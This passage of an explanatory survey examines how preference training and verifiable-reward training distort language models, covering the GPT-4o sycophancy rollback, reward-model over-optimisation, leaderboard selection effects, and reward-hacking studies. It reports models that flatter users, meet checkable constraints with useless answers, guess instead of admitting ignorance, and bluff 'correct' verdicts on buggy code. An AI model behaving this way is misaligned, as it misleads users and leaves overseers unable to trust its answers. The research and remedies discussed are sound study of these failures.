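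OpenAI launched the update with good scores but despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

This looks like erosion, since the earlier version was more balanced and OpenAI blames the changes in training. But OpenAI made several changes at once, so nobody can tell from its account how much the thumbs ratings contributed. If the new system prompt helped, part of the loss was probably suppression.

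OpenAI then changed its release rules. It added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over problems with behaviour, such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to announce even subtle changes. OpenAI had already said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is closer to what users need, but it takes much longer to measure.

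The testers' remarks turned out to be better evidence than the scores, partly because the testers could react to something that nobody had planned to measure. However, this is a single case that became public because the launch went badly, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have felt uneasy about a model that turned out fine. Lambert writes that odd-feeling models are common and that it is hard to identify what's wrong with them. But a vague complaint can be useful even if it isn't enough to stop a launch. OpenAI could probably have found out what felt "slightly off" before the launch by trying the old and new versions on a few dozen conversations in which users described bad plans.

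### When a higher reward means worse answers

In the GPT-4o case, the users who tried the update seemed to like it. A different failure, which researchers call over-optimisation, occurs when the reward model inaccurately predicts what raters want. Training can then keep raising the reward while raters would like the answers less and less.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured in 2022 what happens when a language model is optimised against an imperfect reward model. Human judgements were too expensive for so many tests, so the researchers replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of these pairs to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. As the language model moved away from its starting point,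 its score from the gold model rose and then fell.

The researchers found a simple formula for each of two methods. In best-of-$n$, the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. The other method was reinforcement learning. If $d$ is the square root of the distance $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ from the starting model, the gold scores are roughly

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

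where $a$ and $b$ are constants that differ between the two methods. A larger $a$ means a faster initial gain, and a larger $b$ means that the reward model's errors catch up sooner. With best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back to zero at twice that distance, so going twice as far as the peak wipes out the whole gain. The researchers chose this formula from tests with $n$ up to 1,000, then checked it with $n$ up to 60,000.

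Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A penalty for straying from the starting model made training stop closer to that model, but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from it, so stopping early would have worked as well. The researchers caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

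Some newer methods train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that, with GPT-4 as the judge, the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Correcting for the length of answers didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the 2022 experiment as the closest precedent for its own work, so the basic finding has lasted. These studies don't show whether, or how far, the makers of today's leading models train past the peak.

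The 2022 experiment also can't show harm that raters would miss, because the gold model takes the raters' place. A more accurate reward model would delay the peak, but it would also copy the raters' biases more accurately. For example, if users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a reward model that predicts their ratings perfectly will reward it.

### Confidence after preference training

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70 of every 100 answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* tested this on part of MMLU by comparing the probability that the model gave to each option with how often that option was correct. GPT-4 was "highly calibrated" before post-training, but its calibration was significantly worse afterwards.

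Accuracy scores would not have revealed that GPT-4's confidence became less reliable after post-training. On the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried, GPT-4 did equally well on average before and after preference training. It improved a lot on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. The GPT-4 Technical Report attributes the worse calibration to post-training in general and doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

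In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) later found similar problems in versions of two open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (7 billion), that developers had trained directly on preferences. All three fixes they compared improved calibration. One, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This can't change which option the model ranks first, so its success suggests that the model still had useful information about its confidence, and that at least part of the loss of calibration was reversible.

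In slides about the work, Xiao and colleagues call poor calibration a universal issue across models and training approaches. That may be right, but results from models of this size are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. Users read a model's words rather than its probabilities, so a model with poorly calibrated probabilities might still include wording that signals when an answer is uncertain, although scoring only on accuracy does little to encourage this.

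### Less varied answers

Kirk and colleagues tested whether preference training makes answers more alike. They trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts. One version learned only from about 120,000 example summaries. Another had the same training, followed by reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. The researchers had each version write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, and measured the summaries' variety in three ways.

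The preference-trained model's summaries of the same post were much more similar to each other, by measures of both wording and meaning. A third measure, which counts contradictions between summaries, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, which suggests that the model had settled into a particular style.

The same training improved the summaries, as judged by GPT-4, even for news articles, which the training had not included. Someone who wants one good summary would therefore prefer this model, but might prefer the other one for 16 story ideas, for reasons that wouldn't show up in an evaluation using one answer per prompt.

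The formula for fully successful training suggests one reason for the loss of variety. With $\beta$ at 0.05, if one answer scores just 0.2 higher than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other's by 55, so a few answers can crowd out many that are almost as good. But the formula can't be the whole explanation, because it implies that a larger penalty should preserve more variety. When Kirk and colleagues increased the penalty, both quality and variety fell.

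The same researchers found no meaningful difference in variety between models trained to follow general instructions, though they suspect that their measures work badly on long answers. Applying the summarisation result to today's assistants is therefore risky. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) examines whether examples in a prompt can still steer a model towards different perspectives. If they can, the variety is suppressed and users can recover it by changing their prompts.

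### Public preference leaderboards

Preferences also influence which finished models get attention. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that AI developers use to train reward models. Voters have much the same limits as raters, and their prompts may not represent ordinary use, because developers are overrepresented among the site's users and prompts can't exceed 12,000 characters.

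Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models. They found that some companies tested many unreleased versions privately and published only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Choosing the highest of several noisy scores makes a model look better than it is, which is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. The size of this advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues' simulations put it at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, which is hard to reconcile. Arena replied that these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions vary, and estimated the advantage at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000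 votes. By a rough calculation, the highest-scoring of 27 identical versions, each with a margin of error of ±20 points, would score about 20 points too high on average, which is nearer to Arena's estimate.

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena points out that the margins of error overlap, so the difference could easily be noise. Even so, a company that could publish only the higher score would have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

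Some of that second difference may have been a real improvement. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the site's operators argue that if testing helps companies to optimise for the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". They have a point, because a version that wins more votes with fresh prompts is better at something people want. But GPT-4o's update also did well with the users who tried it before the full release, and its faults became clear only afterwards.

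Companies can use a leaderboard to choose between versions of a model, and they can also train on its data. Singh and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on three mixtures of data, each with a different share from Chatbot Arena. They tested each resulting version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, and used GPT-4o to compare its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
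|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers see this as a sign of overfitting to the leaderboard. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so the result may not carry over to the real rankings. The MMLU scores are also poor evidence of erosion, because they fell only slightly, and less with 70% Arena data than with 30%. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, so it can't show whether the model became more flattering or worse at noticing what a user had left out.

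The leaderboard has since changed some of its rules. In May 2025 the site, then called LMArena, said that all companies could test several versions of a model before release. If a company tests more than 10 in parallel, the published score is now provisional until the released model has collected 2,000 new votes. That should remove most of the advantage from lucky scores. But it doesn't give voters more time or information, so a model that wins by telling people what they want to hear would keep its place.

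## What checkable rewards leave out

Replacing human raters with a program removes one weakness of preference training, because flattery doesn't affect the result of a test suite. But it also removes the raters' main strength, which is that they can notice faults the program doesn't check for. A person who asks for an explanation and gets a single word will mark the answer down, but a program that only counts repeated words will not. The effects of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) therefore depend heavily on what the program checks.

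### From a group of answers to an update

A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often eight.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The difference is the answer's advantage.
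4. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

If three of eight answers pass, the average reward is 0.375, so each passing answer has an advantage of 0.625 and each failing answer has an advantage of −0.375. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

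An answer's advantage applies to everything in it, including habits that the program doesn't check. Suppose a coding agent makes eight attempts at the New York shop's sales report. Four attempts ask about the tax export and four don't. Seven pass, and the one that fails had asked before changing anything. The average reward is 0.875, so the advantages add up to −0.5 for the four attempts that asked and +0.5 for the other four. The update therefore makes asking rarer, even though three of the four attempts that asked also fixed the report.

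Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive a formula for this effect. Suppose a share $h$ of the answers have some habit and earn $\mu_1$ on average, while the rest earn $\mu_0$. In a group of $n$ answers, the expected total advantage of those with the habit is

$$(n-1)\, h\,(1-h)\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

The proof covers a choice between two verdicts, but the same algebra works for any habit that an answer either has or lacks. The direction of the push depends only on whether answers with the habit pass more often than answers without it. If they pass equally often, the average push is zero, but individual groups still push one way or the other by chance, so the habit can drift. The push also shrinks as $h$ approaches zero. Once a model has almost stopped asking questions, few groups contain a question, so training is unlikely to bring the habit back even if answers that ask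 would now pass more often.

### Meeting the constraint without answering the question

Tests of instruction following often add a constraint that a program can check, such as a maximum number of sentences or a word that must appear. The best-known test, IFEval, has 25 types of constraint, and by 2025 even some models with 2 billion parameters scored over 80 on it. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced IFBench, which has 58 new types, one of which requires twice as many statements as questions. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50. The researchers conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's constraints. But they chose the new constraints to be challenging, so part of the gap may be because IFBench is harder.

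A controlled experiment in the same study gives better evidence of poor transfer. The researchers trained a model on constraints with one range of numbers, such as a limit of 20 to 40 sentences, and tested it on another, such as 1 to 20. It did consistently worse than a model trained on the tested range. A model trained on a wider range, which included the tested one, did about as well as the model trained only on the tested range, or better. *VerIF* (2025), which used both programs and an AI judge to check constraints, found more transfer. Its model improved on most of IFEval's constraint types, including some that were not in the training data. Varied training seems to help here, much as varied targets helped in choosing pretraining data.

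Training on constraints also had a drawback. Pyatkin and colleagues applied RLVR to an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tülu 3 that had already been through preference training. The table includes AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares answers to general requests.

| | Before | After RLVR on constraints | After RLVR with a preference reward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
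| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The model's GSM8K score fell by only about a point and its MMLU score by about two, so a developer who watched those benchmarks would have missed most of the damage. In one case, somebody asked a model what price cut would maximise a flower shop's profit, and added requirements about length, keywords and highlighting. The model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never mentioned the price.

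For the last column, the researchers also scored each answer with a reward model. An answer that met at least some constraints gained a point if the reward model rated it highly and lost half a point otherwise. Adding this score recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2 but removed most of the gain on IFBench.

In October 2026, Yoon, Seo and colleagues found the same problem in much stronger models in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. They measured how often a model met IFBench's constraints and had three AI judges rate from 1 to 10 how well it answered the underlying request. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 for quality on one request without a constraint. When the researchers required exactly five numbers in the answer, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which met the constraint but scored 2.00. All the models they compared this way answered well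 without constraints, and those that met the most constraints tended to lose the most quality when constraints were added. Yet Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation platform, measures instruction following only by how often models meet IFBench's constraints.

Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of public Olmo 3 models from before and after RLVR. In every pair, the later model met more constraints but gave worse answers. Olmo 3's training also covered other tasks, so this comparison alone doesn't show that training on constraints caused the decline. The researchers therefore trained small models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) only on constraints, in five set-ups. On average, the models met the constraints on 44.9% of prompts after training, up from 27.0%, while their quality score fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

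Quality fell by an average of 1.26 points even across prompts on which a model met the constraints both before and after training. One prompt was a request to explain what a piece of code does without repeating any word more than five times. The original model gave a useful explanation that met the constraint. After RLVR, the model's entire answer was "config". A likely reason is that shorter answers have fewer chances to break a rule, so they pass more often and training favours them, which penalises useful content even though no rule forbids it.

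### Keeping the answer close to the request

Yoon and colleagues explain the fault with Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, a constraint $c$ and an answer $y$,

$$\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(c \mid x, y) + \log p(y \mid x) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right concerns whether the answer meets the constraint, and the second concerns how likely the answer is given the request alone. The program checks only the first. The researchers' remedy, CALIF, restores the second by using the model from before RLVR as a reference.

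Before training, the reference model answers each prompt once with the constraint and once without. The researchers then calculate how likely it finds each answer given the request alone, as an average log-probability per token. Call these values $\ell_0$ for the answer with the constraint and $\ell_1$ for the one without. During training they calculate the same quantity, $\ell$, for each new answer. If $v$ is the share of constraints that the answer meets, its reward is normally

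$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

An answer that meets none of the constraints earns no reward. An answer like "config" can still earn $v$, but it misses the bonus because it is an unlikely reply to the request. The upper limit is there because repetitive text is easy to predict. When the researchers simply rewarded likelihood in their smallest model, its answers became very repetitive, their average length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

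| Average of five set-ups | Constraints met | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

CALIF kept about 43% of the gain in meeting constraints and all of the original quality. Some of the gain it gave up was not worth keeping, because it came from answers that nobody would want. Strengthening the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model worked much less well. In the smallest model, a penalty strong enough to preserve quality left a gain of less than one point in constraints met, compared with 6.6 points under CALIF.

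AI judges rated the quality under instructions to consider depth and creativity, which may favour longer answers. But CALIF also improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons on three other benchmarks with more detailed criteria, while ordinary RLVR did so in 14. CALIF should work best at preserving what the starting model already does well. If that model often asked clarifying questions, CALIF might help preserve the habit, but the study doesn't test this.

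### Why guessing beats admitting ignorance

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and admitting ignorance earns none. Even a random guess at somebody's birthday has an expected score of 1/365. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, while the tenth gave partial credit but might still score a made-up answer higher. They also point out that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for asking for clarification.

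They propose subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and telling the model the value of $t$. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p > t$. The table shows this score at four levels of confidence. "I don't know" always scores 0, so the model should answer only where the number is positive.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 ($t = 0.5$) | Penalty 3 ($t = 0.75$) | Penalty 9 ($t = 0.9$) |
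|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The paper gives the penalty for $t = 0.75$ as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

Results on OpenAI's web page about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, show that the scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better, although it made almost three times as many errors. If a correct answer earns one point, deducting just 0.05 points per error would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

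The same rule does more harm as a training reward. In GRPO, an "I don't know" that earns 0 has a negative advantage if any other answer in the group passes, and zero advantage if none does. Training can therefore make the model admit ignorance less often, but it never reinforces such admissions.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the result with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained four models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on competition mathematics, and told them in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on problems they had made unanswerable. In one, somebody writes consecutive numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the question gives the average of the rest. The altered version omits the original's statement that the numbers start at 1. After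 standard training, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Standard training cut refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80% in some cases. The researchers also tried replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only a refusal earned the reward. The table shows how often each model refused unanswerable questions after each kind of training.

| Model | Mathematics, standard | Mathematics, with 10% unanswerable | Factual, standard | Factual, with 10% unanswerable |
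|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 16% | 35% |

The change worked well in the three larger models and hardly at all in the smallest. Shi and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minimal, and on most tests it was at most a few points. But the three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, though that test has only 40 problems. The factual results are also less impressive than they look, because every factual question in the test was unanswerable. The answerable questions were all mathematical, so a model could have scored 100% on the factual ones by refusing them all.

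Penalties for errors can cause the opposite problem, making a model abstain too often. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. Before training, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so answering and abstaining would earn the same average reward at a penalty of $0.701/0.299 \approx 2.34$. With a penalty of about 2.9, the trained model still answered 94% of held-out problems and mostly abstained on harder ones. With a penalty of about 9.4, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. It had learned to abstain in general, because updates from problems it found hard also affected its answers to easy ones.

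The highest penalty in the earlier table, 9, is close to the one that caused this collapse. Kalai and colleagues propose that penalty mainly for evaluation and would state the threshold in the prompt, which this experiment didn't do. Still, a sensible scoring rule for a test may not be a sensible reward for training.

A gentler alternative is to have the model state its confidence as well as its answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds a Brier score to the reward, penalising the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model that is right 70% of the time minimises its expected penalty by stating 70%. The paper reports that this improved both accuracy and calibration, whereas right-or-wrong rewards can worsen calibration and lead to more wrong answers on other kinds of problem.

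### What an honest verdict must pay

Bottman and Oblomkov mainly ask when RLVR teaches a model to bluff. Suppose a model must say whether a program is correct or buggy. If it says "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and a checker can confirm this. No finite set of tests can prove that a program is correct, so a reward based on tests will also reward the answer "correct" for any buggy program whose fault the tests miss. To study this, the researchers gave a fixed reward $b$ for "correct" without checking it, and a reward $r$ for "buggy" with a valid counterexample.

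On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns $b$. An honest attempt earns $r$ with probability $p$, the model's success rate at finding counterexamples. If $k$ of the $n$ answers in a group are bluffs, the expected advantage of an honest attempt is

$$\frac{k}{n}(pr - b)$$

So training favours honesty roughly when $pr > b$. One of the models, a 3-billion-parameter coding model, had a success rate $p$ of 0.735, so the reward $r$ for a valid counterexample must be more than $1/0.735 \approx 1.36$ times the reward $b$ for the unchecked verdict. If $b$ is 0.30, $r$ has to exceed about 0.41.

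The table shows this model's results at four reward levels. Before training, it called 66% of the buggy programs buggy and 80% of the correct ones correct.

| $r/b$ | $pr/b$ | Buggy programs called buggy, lowest during training | Buggy programs called buggy, step 100 | Correct programs called correct, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.29 | 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.70 | 1.25 | 0% | 39% | 97% |
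| 2.72 | 2.00 | 50% | 74% | 79% |
| 4.08 | 3.00 | 87% | 93% | 45% |

Just below the threshold, honesty fell to zero and stayed there. Just above it, at 1.25, honesty also fell to zero but then started to recover. The dip occurs because the model learns early in training to stop calling correct programs buggy and, since correct and buggy programs look alike, also stops reporting real bugs. Once its verdicts on correct programs have settled, this effect fades, and whether honesty rises or falls then depends on how $pr$ compares with $b$. A calculation based on the initial size of the effect predicts that honesty should rise from the first step only when $pr/b$ is above about 2.1. When the model was trained at 1.25 on buggy programs alone, the dip disappeared, but within 30 steps the model was calling every correct program buggy.

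Too large a reward for finding bugs made the model worse at recognising correct programs. At a reward ratio of 3, it found almost all the bugs but called fewer than half of the correct programs correct. A second model did similarly, calling 52% of them correct. Someone who measured only the share of bugs found would have chosen the highest reward.

The threshold can also move during training, as the model gets better at finding valid evidence. The researchers tested this on a logic task in which a model had to decide whether a statement followed from a set of rules. At 0.95, just below the threshold, honesty fell and then recovered in all four runs that used the checker. In four control runs that gave rewards at random, with the same average reward at the start, honesty collapsed and did not recover, because random rewards gave the model no reason to improve. The researchers therefore suggest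 starting with a high reward rate and lowering it once the success rate has risen. On a harder version of the task, a model trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at a reward rate that cut the original model's honesty to between 4% and 15%.

The models that learned to bluff on the logic task could still tell the two kinds of case apart. Before the training, the researchers had fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity. It still separated true statements from false ones well in all ten collapsed models they examined. This is closer to suppression than to erosion, although a user would get the wrong answer either way.

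These exact numbers probably don't apply to leading models. The models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and trained for 30 to 200 steps, with only one run at each reward level on the coding task. A larger model may tell correct programs from buggy ones more easily, which would weaken the spillover that causes both the dip and the harm from setting the reward too high. The coding and logic models also gave their verdict at the start of the answer, whereas today's reasoning models usually work through a problem first. The standard form of GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, which moves the threshold. The comparison between a certain reward and an uncertain one should apply better to leading models, because it depends on how the rewards work, not on model size.

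### How much of the damage and the gain is real?

Some of the damage attributed to RLVR has other causes. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports how many factual questions different models left unanswered. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136. A related model trained on examples of reasoning, without reinforcement learning, left 102, and one trained with reinforcement learning left 103. For models with 32 billion parameters, the numbers were 2,492, 76 and 63. Almost all of the drop therefore appeared without RLVR. The count also includes responses from which the researchers' program couldn't extract an answer, so part of the drop may reflect tidier formatting.

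Answering more questions isn't always harmful. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, which was trained from V3 largely with reinforcement learning, left 81. On the questions both models attempted, R1 was more accurate (34.6% against 27.5%) and better calibrated. But its accuracy was modest on the questions that only R1 attempted, so some of its extra answers were probably guesses.

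The gains are uncertain too. Tu and colleagues retested published models under the same conditions, averaging 32 attempts at each problem. Of 14 published scores, eight were higher than the retest and six were lower. On AIME 2024, a short mathematics competition, six of the seven published scores were higher, by as much as 15.8 points. Chance alone can move a score on this test by 3 to 5 points. These comparisons show how unreliable single scores are, but they don't measure how much each model gained from RLVR, which would require testing its starting model the same way.

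A trained model can also look much better than the original without having improved, if the developer gives it ten attempts at each problem and the original only one. A model that solves a problem on 20% of its attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten.

Leaked problems are a third source of error. Given only the first 80% of each problem in MATH-500, an older test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the right final answer 58% of the time. It never did so on problems from AIME 2025, which suggests that its training data included many of the older problems. Leaks also affect the evidence for harm, because many experiments use Qwen models. For instance, Shi and colleagues found that training their Qwen models to refuse unanswerable problems left accuracy on MATH-500 unchanged, but a model that has memorised the answers might score just as well even if its reasoning had got worse.

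The main losses are too large and consistent for such errors to explain. Quality fell in all five of Yoon and colleagues' set-ups, and "config" is obviously a poor explanation of a program. Refusals in Shi and colleagues' experiment fell close to zero in most cases. But both experiments trained small models on narrow rewards. Companies that combine several kinds of reward can do better, and gpt-5-thinking-mini declined half of the questions on SimpleQA, which shows that reasoning models can abstain rather than guess. Tu and colleagues recommend reporting abstention and calibration alongside accuracy. This would expose a loss of that ability, but it would not show whether correct answers had become denser and harder to read.

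## Readable writing as a worked case

At a town hall for developers in January 2026, somebody asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," he replied. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, he said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, a choice he still thought was right. He added that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another", and hoped that later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5.

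This is a developer's own account of tasks competing for limited effort, and OpenAI's announcements are consistent with it. The company presented GPT-4.5 as more natural to talk to and useful for improving writing, whereas its post about GPT-5.2 focused on spreadsheets, presentations, tools and code.

However, users thought GPT-5.2 wrote worse than GPT-4.5, and a decline would be more than neglect in the strict sense. Their judgement doesn't establish erosion, because they were comparing two different products. Coding training may have damaged GPT-5.2's writing, or OpenAI may not have repeated whatever work made GPT-4.5 write well.

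Some users had broader complaints. Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, quotes a reviewer who found a "flatter tone", worse translation and contradictions in the model's work on long documents. These are one person's impressions, and it's hard to act on a description like "unwieldy" until somebody finds a way to measure it.

### Counting the features that slow readers down

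In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) measured features of grammar and wording that earlier research had linked to difficulty for human readers. The table gives examples from the AI-written text they collected.

| Feature | Example | Why it may be hard to read |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | The word order is less usual, and related words are further apart |
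| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader has to reclassify the word |
| Inanimate subject with a verb for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | Readers use whether a subject is alive to work out the sentence |
| Three or more stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | It may be unclear which nouns belong together |
| Long distance between related words | "had water, mold, structural, or insurance claims" | The reader has to hold "had" in memory until "claims" |
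| Rare word combinations | "verified red" | Unpredictable words take longer to read |

The researchers studied 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier, including four Claude models from Anthropic and three versions of GPT-5.6, and five were smaller open models. They collected three kinds of text:

- In chat, 12 of the models each held ten conversations, on topics like getting a first dog. Another AI model played the user.
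- In coding, the nine stronger models each looked for bugs in five software projects and answered questions from a simulated owner. The researchers analysed only the final reply to each message.
- All 14 models wrote essays on seven school assignments, 980 essays in total.

For comparison with people, the researchers used film and television subtitles for chat, posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange for coding, and 2,934 highly rated essays by American school students.

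All nine stronger models used rare word combinations more often than people did, and more often gave verbs such as "bite" an inanimate subject. In conversation, most of them also put grammatically linked words further apart, strung more nouns together, and used more object relative clauses without "that", as in "the book I read".

These comparisons have some weaknesses. The researchers compared models with people on rare combinations and inanimate subjects only in the essays, whose human writers were about 11 to 18 years old. An adult columnist might also use rarer phrases than a teenager. Subtitles are an odd match for chat because film characters seldom give practical advice, such as how to choose a savings account.

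Round-trip translation avoids the need for a comparable human. The researchers had a program translate each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which roughly preserves the meaning but changes the wording. If a feature becomes rarer after the round trip, the model could have expressed the same thing without it. In all three settings, the original text had more rare word combinations than the translation for almost all of the stronger models. The same was largely true of nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and object relatives without "that". Object relatives *with* "that" were less common in the originals, which suggests that the models tend to leave out optional words.

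Machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, whoever wrote the original, so it would probably produce some of these differences by itself. But translation alone can't explain the results for the stronger models, because the effects on rare combinations were small or absent for the two Llama models and the base version of Olmo 3.

The three Olmo models are the most useful for finding a cause, because they belong to one family and all have 7 billion parameters. The differences grew from the base model to the instruct model to the reasoning model, where they were as large as in frontier models. This suggests that something in post-training makes the prose harder, and that size alone doesn't. However, the base model wrote only essays, so all three models can be compared only in the setting where the effects were generally smallest. Post-training also has several stages,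 so Yoon and colleagues' pairs of Olmo 3 models, from before and after RLVR, would allow a cleaner test of whether checkable rewards are responsible.

Clark and colleagues used features of the text as proxies for difficulty and did not ask anyone to read it, so their counts don't measure how much longer a reader would take or what they would misunderstand. The features also miss problems with the order of ideas. In a June post on slhck.info (2026), a user complains that when Claude revises a document, it refutes claims that the document never explained and opens with old data instead of context. A newcomer would be lost in such a document even if every sentence had short dependencies and common words.

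### Can a length penalty change grammar?

Clark and colleagues suspect that the cause is pressure to pack information into fewer tokens. RLVR rewards a correct result whether or not a person could follow the explanation, and a model has limited room for text during a long task. Preference training is a less likely source of compression, because human raters tend to favour longer answers.

To test whether such pressure could change grammar, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to turn simple descriptions of events into sentences. For one event, "He mailed the kids a book" and "He mailed a book to the kids" are both correct, but the first is one token shorter. Other pairs differed only in an optional "that". The reward was

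$$R = c\,f - \lambda\,|y|$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct sentence and 0 otherwise, $f$ is 1 if the format is right and 0 otherwise, $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\lambda$ is the length penalty. The researchers used GRPO and tried four values of $\lambda$, with and without a penalty for straying from the starting model. They ran each combination with three random seeds.

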